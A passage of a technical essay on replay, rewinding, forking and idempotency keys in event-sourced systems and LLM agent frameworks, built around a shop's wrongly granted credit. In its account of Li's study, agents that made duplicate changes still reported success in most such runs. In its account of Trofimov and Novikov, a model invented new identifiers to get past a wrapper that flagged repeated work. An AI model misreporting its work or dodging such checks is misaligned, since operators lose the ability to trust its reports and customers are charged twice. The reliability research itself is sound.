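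*Chronicle* describes a narrower test that runs new code only at chosen steps and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. When new code ran at the chosen steps, the tests flagged every failure that lacked a safeguard and passed the corresponding fixes. Six failures are too few to show how well this works for agents in general.

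### Changed code under a running workflow

Some agents run for weeks, and their developers may release new code during a run. Durable-workflow engines, which keep a long program going through crashes, must handle these code changes. One such engine, Temporal, separates a workflow, the code that determines the order of steps, from activities, which make outside calls such as requests to a language model.

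Suppose the shop runs its agent as this workflow:

1. Ask the model how much credit to grant.
2. Grant the credit.
3. Wait one day.
4. Email the customer.

If the computer crashes during the wait, Temporal runs the workflow code again from the top. When the code reaches the model call, Temporal returns the recorded answer, 500, without calling the model. It does the same for the grant, and the workflow continues waiting. Temporal calls this replay, though it reruns the workflow code and takes only the results of outside calls from the log. The code must therefore request the same steps in the same order every time.

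If the developers swap steps 3 and 4 during the wait, the new code requests an email where the history has a timer. Temporal detects the mismatch and reports an error instead of letting the workflow continue.

A changed prompt can get past this check because Temporal compares an activity's type and identifier with the history, but not its inputs or result. If the workflow passes the prompt to the model activity as an input, developers can edit it without causing an error. Finished model calls keep their old answers, while calls not yet scheduled get the new prompt. One run can therefore contain decisions made under two prompts, and staff need the prompt version on each call to tell them apart. ActiveGraph detects such an edit because its fingerprint covers the whole request.

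One way to handle changes to workflow code is to keep both the old and new paths in it. According to Cadence's *Versioning*, the documentation for a similar engine, developers should replay events with the code version that generated them and use the new code for new steps. Temporal's *Versioning* describes a patch that puts a marker in a run's history when the run takes the new path. A run without the marker takes the old path. Once no old runs remain, developers remove the old path and later the patch. Dapr's *Workflow versioning* describes the same idea for a third engine. These markers resemble Verraes's deployment events, except that each marker belongs to a single run.

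Patches accumulate when workflows last for months. Chavis (2026) presents Temporal's alternative in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*. Developers can pin a workflow to the version on which it started, which avoids patches but requires the company to keep that version running until the workflow finishes. They can also let the workflow move to new versions automatically, though they may then still need patches.

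For agents that run for weeks, Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends pinning each workflow to one version of its code and upgrading at set points. At each of these points, the workflow ends its current run and starts another with a fresh history, and the new run can use the new code. Pinning also fixes any prompt stored in the workflow code, but it does not prevent a provider from changing the model behind the same name.

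Developers may still release a faulty version. Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout* tells them to stop new work from reaching that version, find the affected runs by version, and choose a repair. If a run is stuck but its state is sound, they can move it to a corrected version and let it continue. If the run can safely start over, they can reset it to the beginning on an earlier version.

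Starting a workflow over re-executes its steps but doesn't undo what the first attempt did. If the shop resets its workflow after wrongly granting 500, the agent may correctly grant 50 this time, which raises the balance from 480 to 530. If the grant step sends instruction 8812's number as an idempotency key, the shop ignores the second grant, but the first remains and staff still have to take back 450. Temporal leaves each team to record which workflows can safely start over, and warns that finished ones may need separate compensation.

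## What replay does to the outside world

Suppose the shop's code for handling "Credit granted" adds the amount to the balance and emails the customer. This works when the agent grants the 500. But the next time the shop rebuilds its balances, the program handles event 2 again and sends another email. If a tenth of the shop's 50 million events trigger an email, one rebuild sends five million emails. The mail server can't prevent this, because each request looks the same during a rebuild as it did the first time.

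### Keeping effects out of `apply`

The simplest fix is to move emailing out of `apply`, which should only compute the balance. A separate sender reads new events from the log, emails customers, and stores the position of the last event it processed. A rebuild runs `apply` but not the sender, so it doesn't email customers again.

Prevayler, an early library for rebuilding a program's objects by replaying a log, divides code this way. Business objects, including the recorded transactions, must be deterministic, like `apply`, while communication objects deal with the outside world. The library's website calls it "a common mistake to query or modify other systems" inside a transaction.

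The sender's stored position now matters as much as the log. If a developer resets the position to zero, as they would to rebuild a projection, the sender emails customers about every grant in the shop's history. If the computer crashes after sending an email but before saving the position, the sender repeats that email when it restarts.

### Fowler's gateway

In many existing programs, the code that handles events also makes outside calls, and separating the two would be a lot of work. *Event Sourcing* recommends routing these calls through a gateway, a wrapper around one outside system. Fowler's example is a program that tells customs whenever a ship enters a port. The code for the ship's arrival always calls the gateway, which checks whether the program is processing a new event or replaying an old one:

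```text
notify(ship, port):
    if processing a new event:  send the message to customs
    if replaying:               do nothing
```

The rest of the program needs no special code for replays. But the switch has to depend on the event's position in the log, not on the time. If the shop builds a new projection while the old one is still handling live events, the old one must send emails and the new one must not. When the new projection takes over, it has to start sending exactly where the old one stopped, or a customer will get two emails or none.

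Some outside calls return data the program needs, so a replay must supply that data as well as suppress the call. In Fowler's shipping example, the program also queries an outside service for the value of a ship's cargo on arrival. As in the earlier exchange-rate example, a rebuild needs the value from that day. The gateway therefore stores each response with the event that triggered the query. During a replay, it looks for a stored response for the same event, type of query and cargo, and returns it without contacting the service.

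In Fowler's sample code, the gateway contacts the live service if it finds no stored answer. This is convenient when an event is first processed, but during a replay it can put today's value into last year's state. A safer gateway would stop with an error instead.

Some calls both change something and return an answer, such as an order that returns a delivery date. During replay, the gateway has to suppress the order and return the recorded date. Temporal does the same when it replays an agent's workflow, taking the results of finished outside calls from the history instead of repeating the calls.

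Replay needs more care when the shop adds new features. If the shop starts sending text messages about credit, a replay with the gateway off correctly sends none for old grants. But if the shop wants to notify customers about some of those grants, Fowler suggests special handling for the first replay only, which he admits is "kludgey".

### Delaying effects

Fowler also suggests holding outgoing messages until they are due. If the shop sends its credit emails at the end of each day and staff replace event 2 at noon, the program can recompute the email so that the customer sees only the grant of 50. The gateway can hold the messages until their release time, or the program can wait and append a separate event that triggers them. If the gateway holds them, the correction must also remove the old email from the queue, or the customer will get both the old and new ones.

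A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it makes every customer wait, including those whose grants were right. It can also hold up the agent. An agent can keep working while an email waits in a queue, but an agent that books a flight may need the confirmation number before it can take the next step.

### The output-commit problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before the term "event sourcing" existed. They wanted programs running across several computers to recover from a crash by returning to a saved state and continuing from there. The programs could all return to an earlier state together, but people and devices outside could not. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which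 can't recover money it has paid out.

The output-commit problem is how to ensure, before releasing any output, that the system can recover the state that produced it. Suppose the shop emails the customer about the 500 and crashes before storing event 2. After the restart, the log contains only the first grant and the balance is 100, but the customer has an email about a grant the shop has no record of.

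Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini published a solution in 1985, and the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes it in detail. Under earlier methods, a program had to store each incoming message safely before acting on it. Their method is faster because it lets programs act first and store later. It attaches to each message a list of the earlier messages it depends on. A message to another program inside the system can go out immediately, because the system can roll that program back too. A message to anything outside the system has to wait until everything on its list is in permanent storage.

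The rule for the shop is to store the event before sending the email. This allows the opposite failure, in which the program crashes after storing the event and never sends the email. A transactional outbox keeps the email from being lost by saving it together with the event before it is sent.

Output commit protects against crashes but not against mistakes. Even if the shop safely stores the grant of 500 before it sends the email, the email will still be wrong.

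Strom and Yemini's method also assumes that a program given the same state and the same messages always does the same thing. A program recovering from a crash may resend some messages, but because of this assumption they will be identical to the originals, including their sequence numbers, so the receiver can delete the copies. The assumption often doesn't hold for language-model agents.

### Comparing what was sent with what should have been sent

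A gateway that suppresses calls prevents new emails during a replay, but it doesn't correct the ones already sent. If the shop replaces event 2 and replays the log with calls suppressed, the balance is right, but the customer still believes the grant was 500.

*Retroactive Event* therefore has the gateway record every outgoing message as an event. During the correction, the gateway sends nothing, but it collects the messages that the program would have sent in the corrected history. It then compares them with the messages that the program did send. Suppose the shop emails customers after every grant and purchase:

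| After event | Sent | Should have been sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 granted | 100 granted |
| 2 | 500 granted | 50 granted |
| 3 | 120 spent, 480 left | 120 spent, 30 left |

The first pair matches, so the gateway discards it. The other four messages form one list of two that the shop should not have sent and another of two that it should have sent. The comparison has to ignore details such as the time of sending, or no pair would match.

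The program can produce these lists the same way for any outside system, but acting on them takes code written for each system. In Fowler's shipping example, the program sends customs a cancellation for every message on the first list, then sends every message on the second. This assumes an agency that readily accepts corrections, which Fowler presents as a fantasy. The shop can't cancel an email, and two new emails with different numbers would confuse the customer more, so it should send one email that explains the mistake. Fowler expects some corrections to need a person, who can at least start from the lists.

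The second list is complete only if fixed rules determine the messages. If the agent wrote the email itself, the replay can't produce the text of the corrected version, so somebody has to write it or run the agent again.

The same comparison is necessary after a bug fix. In the earlier example, where a bug ignored first grants, the shop would have emailed the customer that 380 was left, and nothing in the recomputed state would explain that figure. Verraes objects to this kind of replay because the wrong result, not the corrected one, caused the outside effect. The shop needs a stored event containing the text it sent.

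*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a record turns out to be wrong, the owner can then find a limited set of effects to compensate for. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified had any rollback mechanism.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

Gateways handle replay, during which the program should make no outside calls. In a retry or a re-execution, the program does make outside calls, and some may repeat calls that have already succeeded. To recognise these repeats, the receiver stores each call's idempotency key with its response, and returns that response if the key arrives again. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details.

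An agent can't safely replace keys by checking whether its first request worked, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows. Suppose the agent asks a bank to pay a customer £50, the request times out, and the payment doesn't appear in the list of payments. The agent has to send the request again if the first one never arrived, but doing so pays the customer twice if the first one is only slow. The agent can't tell which has happened until the slow payment goes through. Any agent that always completes the payment when a request is lost will therefore pay twice when a request is slow enough.

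Li tested nine models on simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When the service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models made a duplicate change in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they made a duplicate in 56% of runs. In a further test, the network delivered a request twice without an error, so the agents had no reason to check, and the duplicate rate was 74%.

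If a service promises to finish every request within a known time, the agent can wait that long and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting for 120 seconds led to exactly the right changes in 99% of runs. Waiting worked less well when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Method (four models) | Exactly the right changes | Simulated time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
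| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

The remaining failures with keys came from how the agents used them. Across the tests with slow requests, agents retried with their original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of those retries led to a duplicate. In two more retries, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

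The agents' reports were little help in finding these errors. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### When a restored agent writes a new key

Li's agents could usually reuse a key because the first request was still in their conversation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state. Restoring an agent to a checkpoint from before the request removes everything after that point from the conversation, including the request and its key, but the bank still has a record of the payment.

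Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this in *ACRFence* in March 2026 with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent had to transfer money through a simulated bank that used a unique reference to recognise repeated requests. In the paper's example, the agent creates a reference and sends $500 to Bob. A later step fails, and the software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then creates a new reference and sends another $500, which the bank treats as a separate transfer.

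The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten runs with a restore and in none of ten runs without one. This is good evidence that restoring caused the duplicates in this setup. It doesn't show how often they happen in practice, because the test used one agent, one model and simulated services, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to variation between runs of a language model, but that only partly explains what happened with the transfer. A unique reference is meant to differ each time, so an ordinary program that created one after the checkpoint would also send a new one after a restore. Durable-workflow engines avoid this by recording the random value and reusing it. The agent in the test could have done the same with a reference stored outside the restored conversation.

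The researchers also looked for reports of problems with tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents, and found some for every framework. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, n8n users discussed repeated charges after retries, and LangGraph could run a tool again when an agent resumed. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Because the survey relies on bug reports, forum posts and documentation, it can't show how common the problem is. Some of the reported problems also had causes other than a restore, such as OpenHands agents working in parallel and repeating each other's changes.

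### Who should choose the key

Letting the model choose the key is unreliable even without a restore. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated apps. A block may put an item in a cart, save an address and then fail on the third call, so the agent rewrites the block and runs it again. The paper estimates that about a quarter of these recoveries did harm, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. The estimate is based mostly on shopping tasks and a few agent setups.

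They then tried 17 such cases with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and a wrapper that returned the stored result whenever the model repeated an identifier. Six recoveries did harm without the wrapper and five did with it, not a detectable difference. In another version of the test, the wrapper reported a conflict three times when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model got around it by using a new identifier. *When to Cross the Rubicon* by Mohammadi and colleagues, which Trofimov and Novikov cite, reports new identifiers in 29 of 66 recoveries.

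Li's agents did much better, but they used different models. They also mostly had to repeat a single call, while gpt-oss-20b had to match identifiers to calls in code it was rewriting.

The software around the agent could instead compute a key from the request itself, such as from the customer and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov checked this against 30 harmful recoveries. In 14 to 18 of them, depending on which details went into the key, it would have matched every harmful call to an earlier one. It could not have caught the recoveries in which the agent ordered the wrong product for the first time. The key would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 recoveries, 23 of them harmless. For example, an agent may need to add the same product again after emptying the cart. In the shop, if staff granted a customer 50 on Monday and another 50 on Tuesday, a key made from the customer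 and the amount could block the second grant.

A better key is based on the reason for the action. Li suggests that the software keep one key for each intended action and use it in place of any new key the model supplies on a retry. The shop could again base the key on the instruction's number, 8812, create it before the model runs, and store it where a restore can't remove it. The shop would then recognise a repeat even if the agent reworded its request or forgot the first one. If an instruction calls for two grants, each needs its own key, and the shop would have to identify each grant by its purpose because a re-executed agent may make them in a different order.

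### Returning the recorded response or forking

A stable key creates a new problem when the agent makes a different request after a restore. Suppose the shop restores the agent to the moment before it wrongly granted 500, and the agent now correctly asks to grant 50 with the same key. If the shop returns the stored response, the agent reads that it has granted 500. If the shop follows Stripe's rule, it rejects the request because the amount is different. Rejection is safer because it reveals the earlier grant.

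Zheng and colleagues propose a layer between the agent and its tools to handle such cases. It would log every irreversible call, with its inputs and response, outside the state that a restore rewinds. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and checking those that express the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the intent was the same, the layer would return the recorded response without making the call. If it was different, the layer would block the call, show the agent the earlier one, and require an explicit fork, a second history that branches from the first at that point.

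In the shop, a second request for 500 would get the old response, and the balance would stay at 480. A request for 50 would be blocked until someone decided what to do about the 500. Forking alone wouldn't fix the account, because the agent's two separate histories act on the same balance. As with the restarted workflow, the shop still has to take back 450, and the agent can request that only if it can see the earlier grant.

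The proposal also covers single-use approvals. A restored agent may still hold an approval it has already used, so the layer would warn the agent before it makes the call. The service should also keep its own list of used approvals. In the researchers' tests, a service with such a list rejected every reused approval.

Zheng and colleagues did not build the layer, so nobody knows how often its model would judge intent correctly. If the model mistook a repeat for a new payment, Bob would be paid twice, and if it mistook a new payment for a repeat, he would go unpaid while the agent reported success. The second mistake is a real risk, given how often Trofimov and Novikov found that a task required an identical call. For payments and credit, developers could reduce both risks by listing the fields that define each action, including the instruction behind it, and having an ordinary program compare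 them. Zheng and colleagues chose a language model so that developers would not have to do this work for every new tool.

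## Rewinding and forking in agent frameworks

Many agent frameworks can return an agent to an earlier point or start a fork from it. They rewind the agent's own history, which is a different log from the shop's. Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, calls this history a session. A session contains the prompt and every tool call, tool result and response, and the toolkit saves it to disk automatically.

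The two logs from the day of the mistake might look like this:

| Agent's history | Customer's stream in the shop's log |
|---|---|
| | 1. Credit granted: 100 |
| 1. Instruction 8812: "grant 50" | |
| 2. Balance lookup, result 100 | |
| 3. Tool call: grant 500 | 2. Credit granted: 500 |
| 4. Tool result: success | |
| 5. Reply: "Done" | |
| | 3. Credit spent: 120 |

If the agent's operators rewind it to record 2, its history contains an unfinished instruction and a balance of 100, but the customer's account still stands at 480. The agent may then grant the credit again, much as the restored agent in Zheng and colleagues' test sent Bob a second $500. Correcting the shop's log doesn't change the agent's history. After the shop takes back 450, that history still shows a successful grant of 500, and the correction reaches the agent only if somebody adds it to the conversation or the agent looks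 up the account.

Four designs show how much frameworks differ when an agent goes back:

| System | Stores | Restores | Runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A checkpoint after each step | The workflow's state at the chosen checkpoint | Every later step, including outside calls |
| OpenHands SDK | Events, plus a file of current settings | The conversation and the latest settings | Whatever the agent still has to do |
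| ActiveGraph | Events, including model and tool responses | A graph computed from the events | Steps after a fork, and calls whose request has changed |
| L3M | Records, plus old copies of edited files | The conversation and those files | Whatever the agent does next |

### Re-executing the later steps

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of nodes. Each node is a piece of code that can call a model or a tool. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two ways to go back. A "replay" resumes from an old checkpoint, and a "fork" changes the saved state before resuming. In both cases, LangGraph keeps the results from before the checkpoint and runs every later node again, including its model calls and requests to other systems. Both are therefore re-execution, even though the first is called a replay.

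Requests for a person's approval also happen again. If a manager had to approve the shop's grant and the operators return to a checkpoint from before the approval, the manager has to approve it again. If they return to a checkpoint from just after the approval, the restored state includes it, and the agent can make a second grant without asking.

The operators can use a fork to tell the restored agent about the first grant. They edit the checkpoint to record that event 2 already exists, so the agent starts from an accurate account of the shop. LangGraph saves the edited state as a new checkpoint and leaves the original history intact.

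The size of a step limits where an agent can return to. A LangGraph workflow can contain a smaller workflow, which by default counts as one step. If the shop puts the balance lookup, the grant and the email into such a smaller workflow, operators who want to return to the point between the grant and the email have to go back to the lookup, and the grant runs again. Developers can avoid this by giving the smaller workflow its own checkpoints.

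Resuming after a crash works differently from deliberately rewinding. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, developers should wrap each outside call in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves. When the workflow resumes, LangGraph reuses the saved results, as Temporal does, and reruns only unfinished tasks. It may therefore repeat a grant that was in progress at the crash, so the guide recommends idempotency keys.

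Developers also choose how often LangGraph saves. The fastest mode saves only when a run ends or pauses, so a crash in the middle loses the record of every step, including any in which the agent granted credit. The safest mode saves before each new step, which slows the run slightly but means a crash leaves at most one step in doubt.

### Keeping events beside current settings

The OpenHands SDK, a toolkit for coding agents, appends each message, tool call and result to a log as an event. It keeps settings, such as the agent's status and the rule for when a user must approve an action, in a separate file that it rewrites after each change. To resume a conversation, it loads the file and replays the events. Because the file contains only the latest settings, the resumed agent runs under the current approval rule, even if a different rule applied when it made its mistake. The SDK has an event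 type for changes to settings, which may let an investigator find the old rule in the log.

Keeping this log takes very little time or storage. In the test on 433 recorded conversations, *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* reports a median of 0.20 milliseconds to save an event and 0.40 milliseconds to save a tool call with its result. The median conversation took up 380 KB and the longest 3.4 MB. Recovery after a crash, including the search for tool calls without a result, took a median of 7.4 milliseconds. That time doesn't include restoring files or finding out what an unfinished call did.

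According to OpenHands' documentation, a tool call without a result usually means the action is waiting for approval or execution. After a crash, it can also mean the tool finished but the program stopped before saving the result. If the search finds the shop's call to grant 500, the program still has to check the shop's log for event 2.

When a conversation grows too long for the model, the SDK replaces older events in the model's input with a summary, but keeps the originals in the log and stores the summary as another event. An investigator can therefore check whether the model's input contained the instruction to grant 50 or only a summary that left out the amount.

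In a 15-day comparison with real users, the new SDK had 61% fewer system failures than its predecessor. This is weak evidence for event sourcing, because most of the failures it avoided came from network connections that the new design no longer needed.

### Serving recorded responses

Nakajima's ActiveGraph represents even the agent's rules as events, so it has no separate settings file. The runtime computes a graph of objects, such as questions and claims, and the relations between them. Pieces of code called behaviours run when particular changes to the graph occur. A behaviour may call a model or a tool, and it appends its results as new events. Each event can record which event caused it.

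The runtime caches tool results as well as model responses. The fingerprint of a model request covers the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and output format. The fingerprint of a tool call covers the tool's name and inputs, which could be insufficient if the tool's answer changes. If the shop's agent looks up the same balance before and after a purchase, both calls have the same name and inputs but different results. The runtime would also need the order of the calls to return the right result.

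The cache makes replay repeatable only if the rest of the code is repeatable too. ActiveGraph therefore has a determinism contract for behaviours:

- They must take times from recorded events, and random values and identifiers from the event or the runtime.
- They may contact other systems only through the runtime's model and tool functions.
- They must not depend on shared variables that change between runs.

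Nothing enforces the contract when a developer writes the code, so a behaviour that reads the computer's clock works normally at first and causes problems later.

ActiveGraph's two replay modes treat such a behaviour differently. In permissive mode, the default, the runtime takes the recorded events from the log and uses the cache wherever a fingerprint matches. In strict mode, it reruns the behaviours with the stored responses, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. If a behaviour wrote the current time into an event, permissive replay would succeed, while strict replay would identify the event where the times differ. Strict mode is the better choice for an investigation because it also reports an edited prompt as a difference instead of making a new model call.

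A successful strict replay shows that the code and the stored responses together reproduce the log, but the shop's agent would still pass the replay with its grant of 500.

ActiveGraph can also fork a run. Suppose a run has 200 steps and a developer wants to change a setting at step 150. The runtime copies the earlier events to a new log, rebuilds the graph with the stored responses, and runs live from step 150 onward. If the fork is as long as the original, the developer pays for 51 steps instead of 200. Both runs have the same event identifiers up to the fork, so anyone can check that they share a history. The runtime can also list the objects and relations that differ between them after the fork.

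A fork that reuses the first 149 steps still runs the other 51, which can repeat actions outside the system. If the original run emailed a customer at steps 120 and 170, the fork takes the result of step 120 from the log but may send the step 170 email a second time. Developers who want to experiment have to disconnect tools that can take such actions first.

ActiveGraph's demonstration researches three companies for an investor and writes a memo on each. The run produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, in less than 30 seconds. Nakajima ran it twice and got identical logs, but every model and tool response came from recorded fixtures (files prepared in advance), so the responses could not vary between runs. The run does show that the record-keeping works, since a reader can trace a claim about a company's revenue back to the source document and the model request that produced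 it.

The demonstration doesn't reverse any external effects, because it works offline and its 48 tool calls changed nothing outside the program. Nakajima acknowledges that a tool with side effects still changes the outside world when it first runs, and that only the record of the change can be replayed. ActiveGraph also has no snapshots yet, so the runtime would have to replay a run of a million events in full.

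### Restoring files as well

Amazon's L3M runtime computes what the model sees from an append-only log of numbered records. Eisenach and colleagues treat replay, continuing, rewinding and forking as one computation over different prefixes of this log, where a prefix is everything up to a chosen record:

```text
view(p) = fold(records 1 … p)

continue:  p is the last record
rewind:    p is an earlier record, and the same agent resumes
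fork:      p is an earlier record, and a new agent starts
```

In a replay, the program computes the view for whichever prefix somebody wants to examine.

A rewind adds a record to the log and deletes nothing. If the shop's operators rewound the agent to record 2, L3M would append a record that retracts records 3 to 5. The model would then receive only the instruction and the balance lookup, but staff could still find the grant in the full log. A program could use the retracted records to warn the agent about actions it has already taken.

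Stately's *The event log* describes a similar design in a toolkit that is still in alpha. Its log contains only inputs from outside the workflow, such as user messages, timers and the results of finished calls, and everything else follows from them. To rewind, a developer copies a prefix of the log to a new log and appends different events. The guide recommends saving snapshots only when no call is in progress, because a snapshot can't include a running call.

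Unlike the other three designs, L3M also restores files. Before one of its file tools changes a file, the runtime saves the old contents in Git. Rewinding to an earlier turn restores every file these tools have changed since then and resets the agent's Git branches, its separate lines of work. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a restored file matches the original if Git returns exactly what it stored. Git eventually deletes old copies, after which the runtime can no longer restore them.

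A rewind can't undo web requests, commands that have already run, or changes pushed to another Git repository. L3M lets agents push without review if a person has already limited which repositories they can reach, so operators shouldn't assume that every unreviewed action can be undone.

### What a checkpoint covers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. They sort the checkpoints into three groups by what they cover:

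- **Framework:** LangGraph and CrewAI save messages, progress and intermediate results, but not the files an agent works on.
- **Workspace:** the agents Hermes and Cline save project files. Cline can restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, and it leaves out files larger than 10 MB.
- **Whole machine:** E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud computers, saves the machine's files and memory, including running programs.

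Restoring a checkpoint resets only the state it covers. The agent then continues with that restored state, other state that may be newer or older, and the outside world as it is now. For example, suppose a coding agent repairs a file and the repair passes a test. If the user then restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the history still includes the passed test even though the repair is gone.

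A larger checkpoint avoids this mismatch, but it can undo too much. If the shop kept its database on the same machine as the agent, restoring the machine would erase every order customers had placed since the checkpoint.

To measure how often restored agents run into trouble, Wu and colleagues used 347 tasks from two benchmarks, which involve terminal commands, databases and a simulated household. They ran each task on five systems, for 1,735 executions in all. In each, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery method and looked for five kinds of failure:

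| Failure after a restore | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked state the agent needed | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| The agent relied on outside conditions that had changed | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Running again led to a different outcome | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
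| The agent had lost its record of an external effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 2% |

E2B's checkpoints had no gaps or mismatches inside the machine, but half of its agents still took a different path when they ran again, so saving more of an agent's environment doesn't make its next decision repeatable.

These percentages measure mismatches that could affect a task, not tasks that later failed. Wu and colleagues ran the later steps three times to look for different outcomes, so a single rerun would probably have found fewer. They also caution against ranking the systems, which save checkpoints at different times.

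The 2% for lost external effects is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything outside the test. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 of the 96. When they saved the checkpoint before the action, recovery went wrong in 93. The shop's agent resembles these workflows more than the benchmark tasks, though a real interruption would seldom fall between an action and its checkpoint.

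Vague wording can also mislead a restored agent. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend storing specific values instead. If the shop's agent has saved "offer a membership if the current balance is over 300", it can apply the plan to a different balance after a restore. Saving "balance 480 at stream position 3" would let the program check whether the figure is out of date.

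### Uses of a fork

Forking can help developers find the cause of a mistake, because they can change one input and compare repeated runs, as in the test of the membership offer. If the shop suspected that its agent had copied the 500 from an example in the credit tool's description, it could fork the agent's history just before the call and compare several runs with the example to several without it.

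Testing every step this way takes a lot of computation. In a 200-step run, forking once from each step would mean re-executing 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 steps. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting which events re-execution would identify as causes, without re-executing any steps. Because these predictions can be wrong, developers could use them to choose a few forks to run instead of relying on the predictions alone.

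Forks also help developers compare alternatives from the same starting point. OpenHands suggests forking a conversation to investigate a faulty code change, test a change to one setting, or continue with an agent that has different tools. The fork gets its own copy of the events, so the original remains available as evidence. Anthropic's *Session Management* recommends forks for similar experiments.

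A fair comparison needs more than one run of each alternative. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents often took a different path from the same checkpoint even when nobody had changed anything, so a difference between two forks may be due to chance. Forks can also interfere with each other if they write to the same files or the same customer's account. E2B avoids this for files by creating several separate machines from one snapshot.

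Forking is most directly useful for undo as a way to rehearse a repair. The shop could fork the agent's history at its end, so the fork still contains the grant of 500, and connect the credit tool to a copy of the customer's stream. Staff would then tell the forked agent to correct its mistake. If it requests a reduction of 500, the copy's balance falls from 480 to −20, and staff can discard the fork without touching the real account. If it requests 450, the copy shows the right balance of 30.

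Staff should then send that exact request to the real shop, because the agent might choose a different amount if it ran again. They should include the stream position from which they made the copy, so that the event store rejects the correction if the customer has bought something since the rehearsal. Staff can then repeat the rehearsal with the new balance.

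## Keeping the log and the real change in step

A repair based on the log is right only if the log matches what happened. The two can differ when one action has to change two stores that share no transaction, such as the shop's log and a payment company's records. Developers call this a dual write. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* gives the example of a program that saves data in its database and sends a message to notify other programs.

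Suppose a customer returns an £80 jacket from a £200 order, and the shop's agent refunds the customer's card through an outside payment service. The program has to make the refund and record it. If it crashes between the two writes, the damage depends on which came first:

| Order of writes | After the crash | Effect on a later undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, then event | The customer has £80, but the log has no refund | Staff who search the log for the agent's mistakes miss this one |
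| Event, then refund | The log has a refund that the customer never received | A compensating charge takes £80 from a customer who got nothing |

Two stores can also disagree without a crash. *Online Event Processing* (Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen, 2019) points out that two simultaneous changes to one record may reach the stores in different orders. Suppose the agent mistakenly sets a delivery address to Leeds just as the customer sets it to York. If the log ends with York and the database with Leeds, staff who read the log will conclude that the customer has already overwritten the mistake, while parcels keep going to Leeds.

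Two-phase commit is an old remedy in which every database first confirms that it can make a change, and all of them roll back if one can't. Each change therefore depends on every database being available. Pritchett, in *Base* (2008), calculates that two databases that are each available 99.9% of the time are both available only 99.8% of the time, which adds 43 minutes of downtime a month. Many systems don't support two-phase commit, and a shop can't add it to someone else's payment service.

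### The transactional outbox

The transactional outbox avoids the problem by keeping both writes in one database and sending the message later. Chris Richardson, a software architect, explains in *Pattern: Transactional outbox* that a program can't safely send the message during the transaction, because the transaction may still fail, or after it, because the program may crash before sending it.

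Suppose the shop stores only the current state of its orders, and its warehouse has a separate database. When the jacket comes back, the outbox works like this:

1. In one transaction, the shop's program marks the jacket as returned and adds a message for the warehouse to a table called the outbox.
2. The database commits both changes or neither.
3. A separate process, the relay, reads the message, delivers it, and deletes it from the outbox once the warehouse confirms receipt.
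4. The warehouse's program looks up the message's identifier in a table of messages it has already handled. If the identifier is new, the program adds the jacket to stock and stores the identifier in one transaction. Otherwise it discards the message.

Like the shop's email sender, the relay may resend a message after a crash. The outbox therefore guarantees at-least-once delivery, so the warehouse has to check identifiers for duplicates.

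Step 4 needs its own transaction, which both restocks the jacket and stores the identifier, because a crash between the two would cause the jacket to be counted twice. Pritchett, who worked at eBay, described the same arrangement for totals of what each user had bought and sold. His program removes a message from the queue only after committing the new total and the message's identifier to the database.

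Some messaging software guarantees that it will process each message exactly once, but the guarantee usually doesn't cover work outside that software. According to *Handling duplicate messages using the Idempotent consumer pattern* (2020), Apache Kafka discards duplicate messages that a receiving program produces, but the program still repeats its own database transaction.

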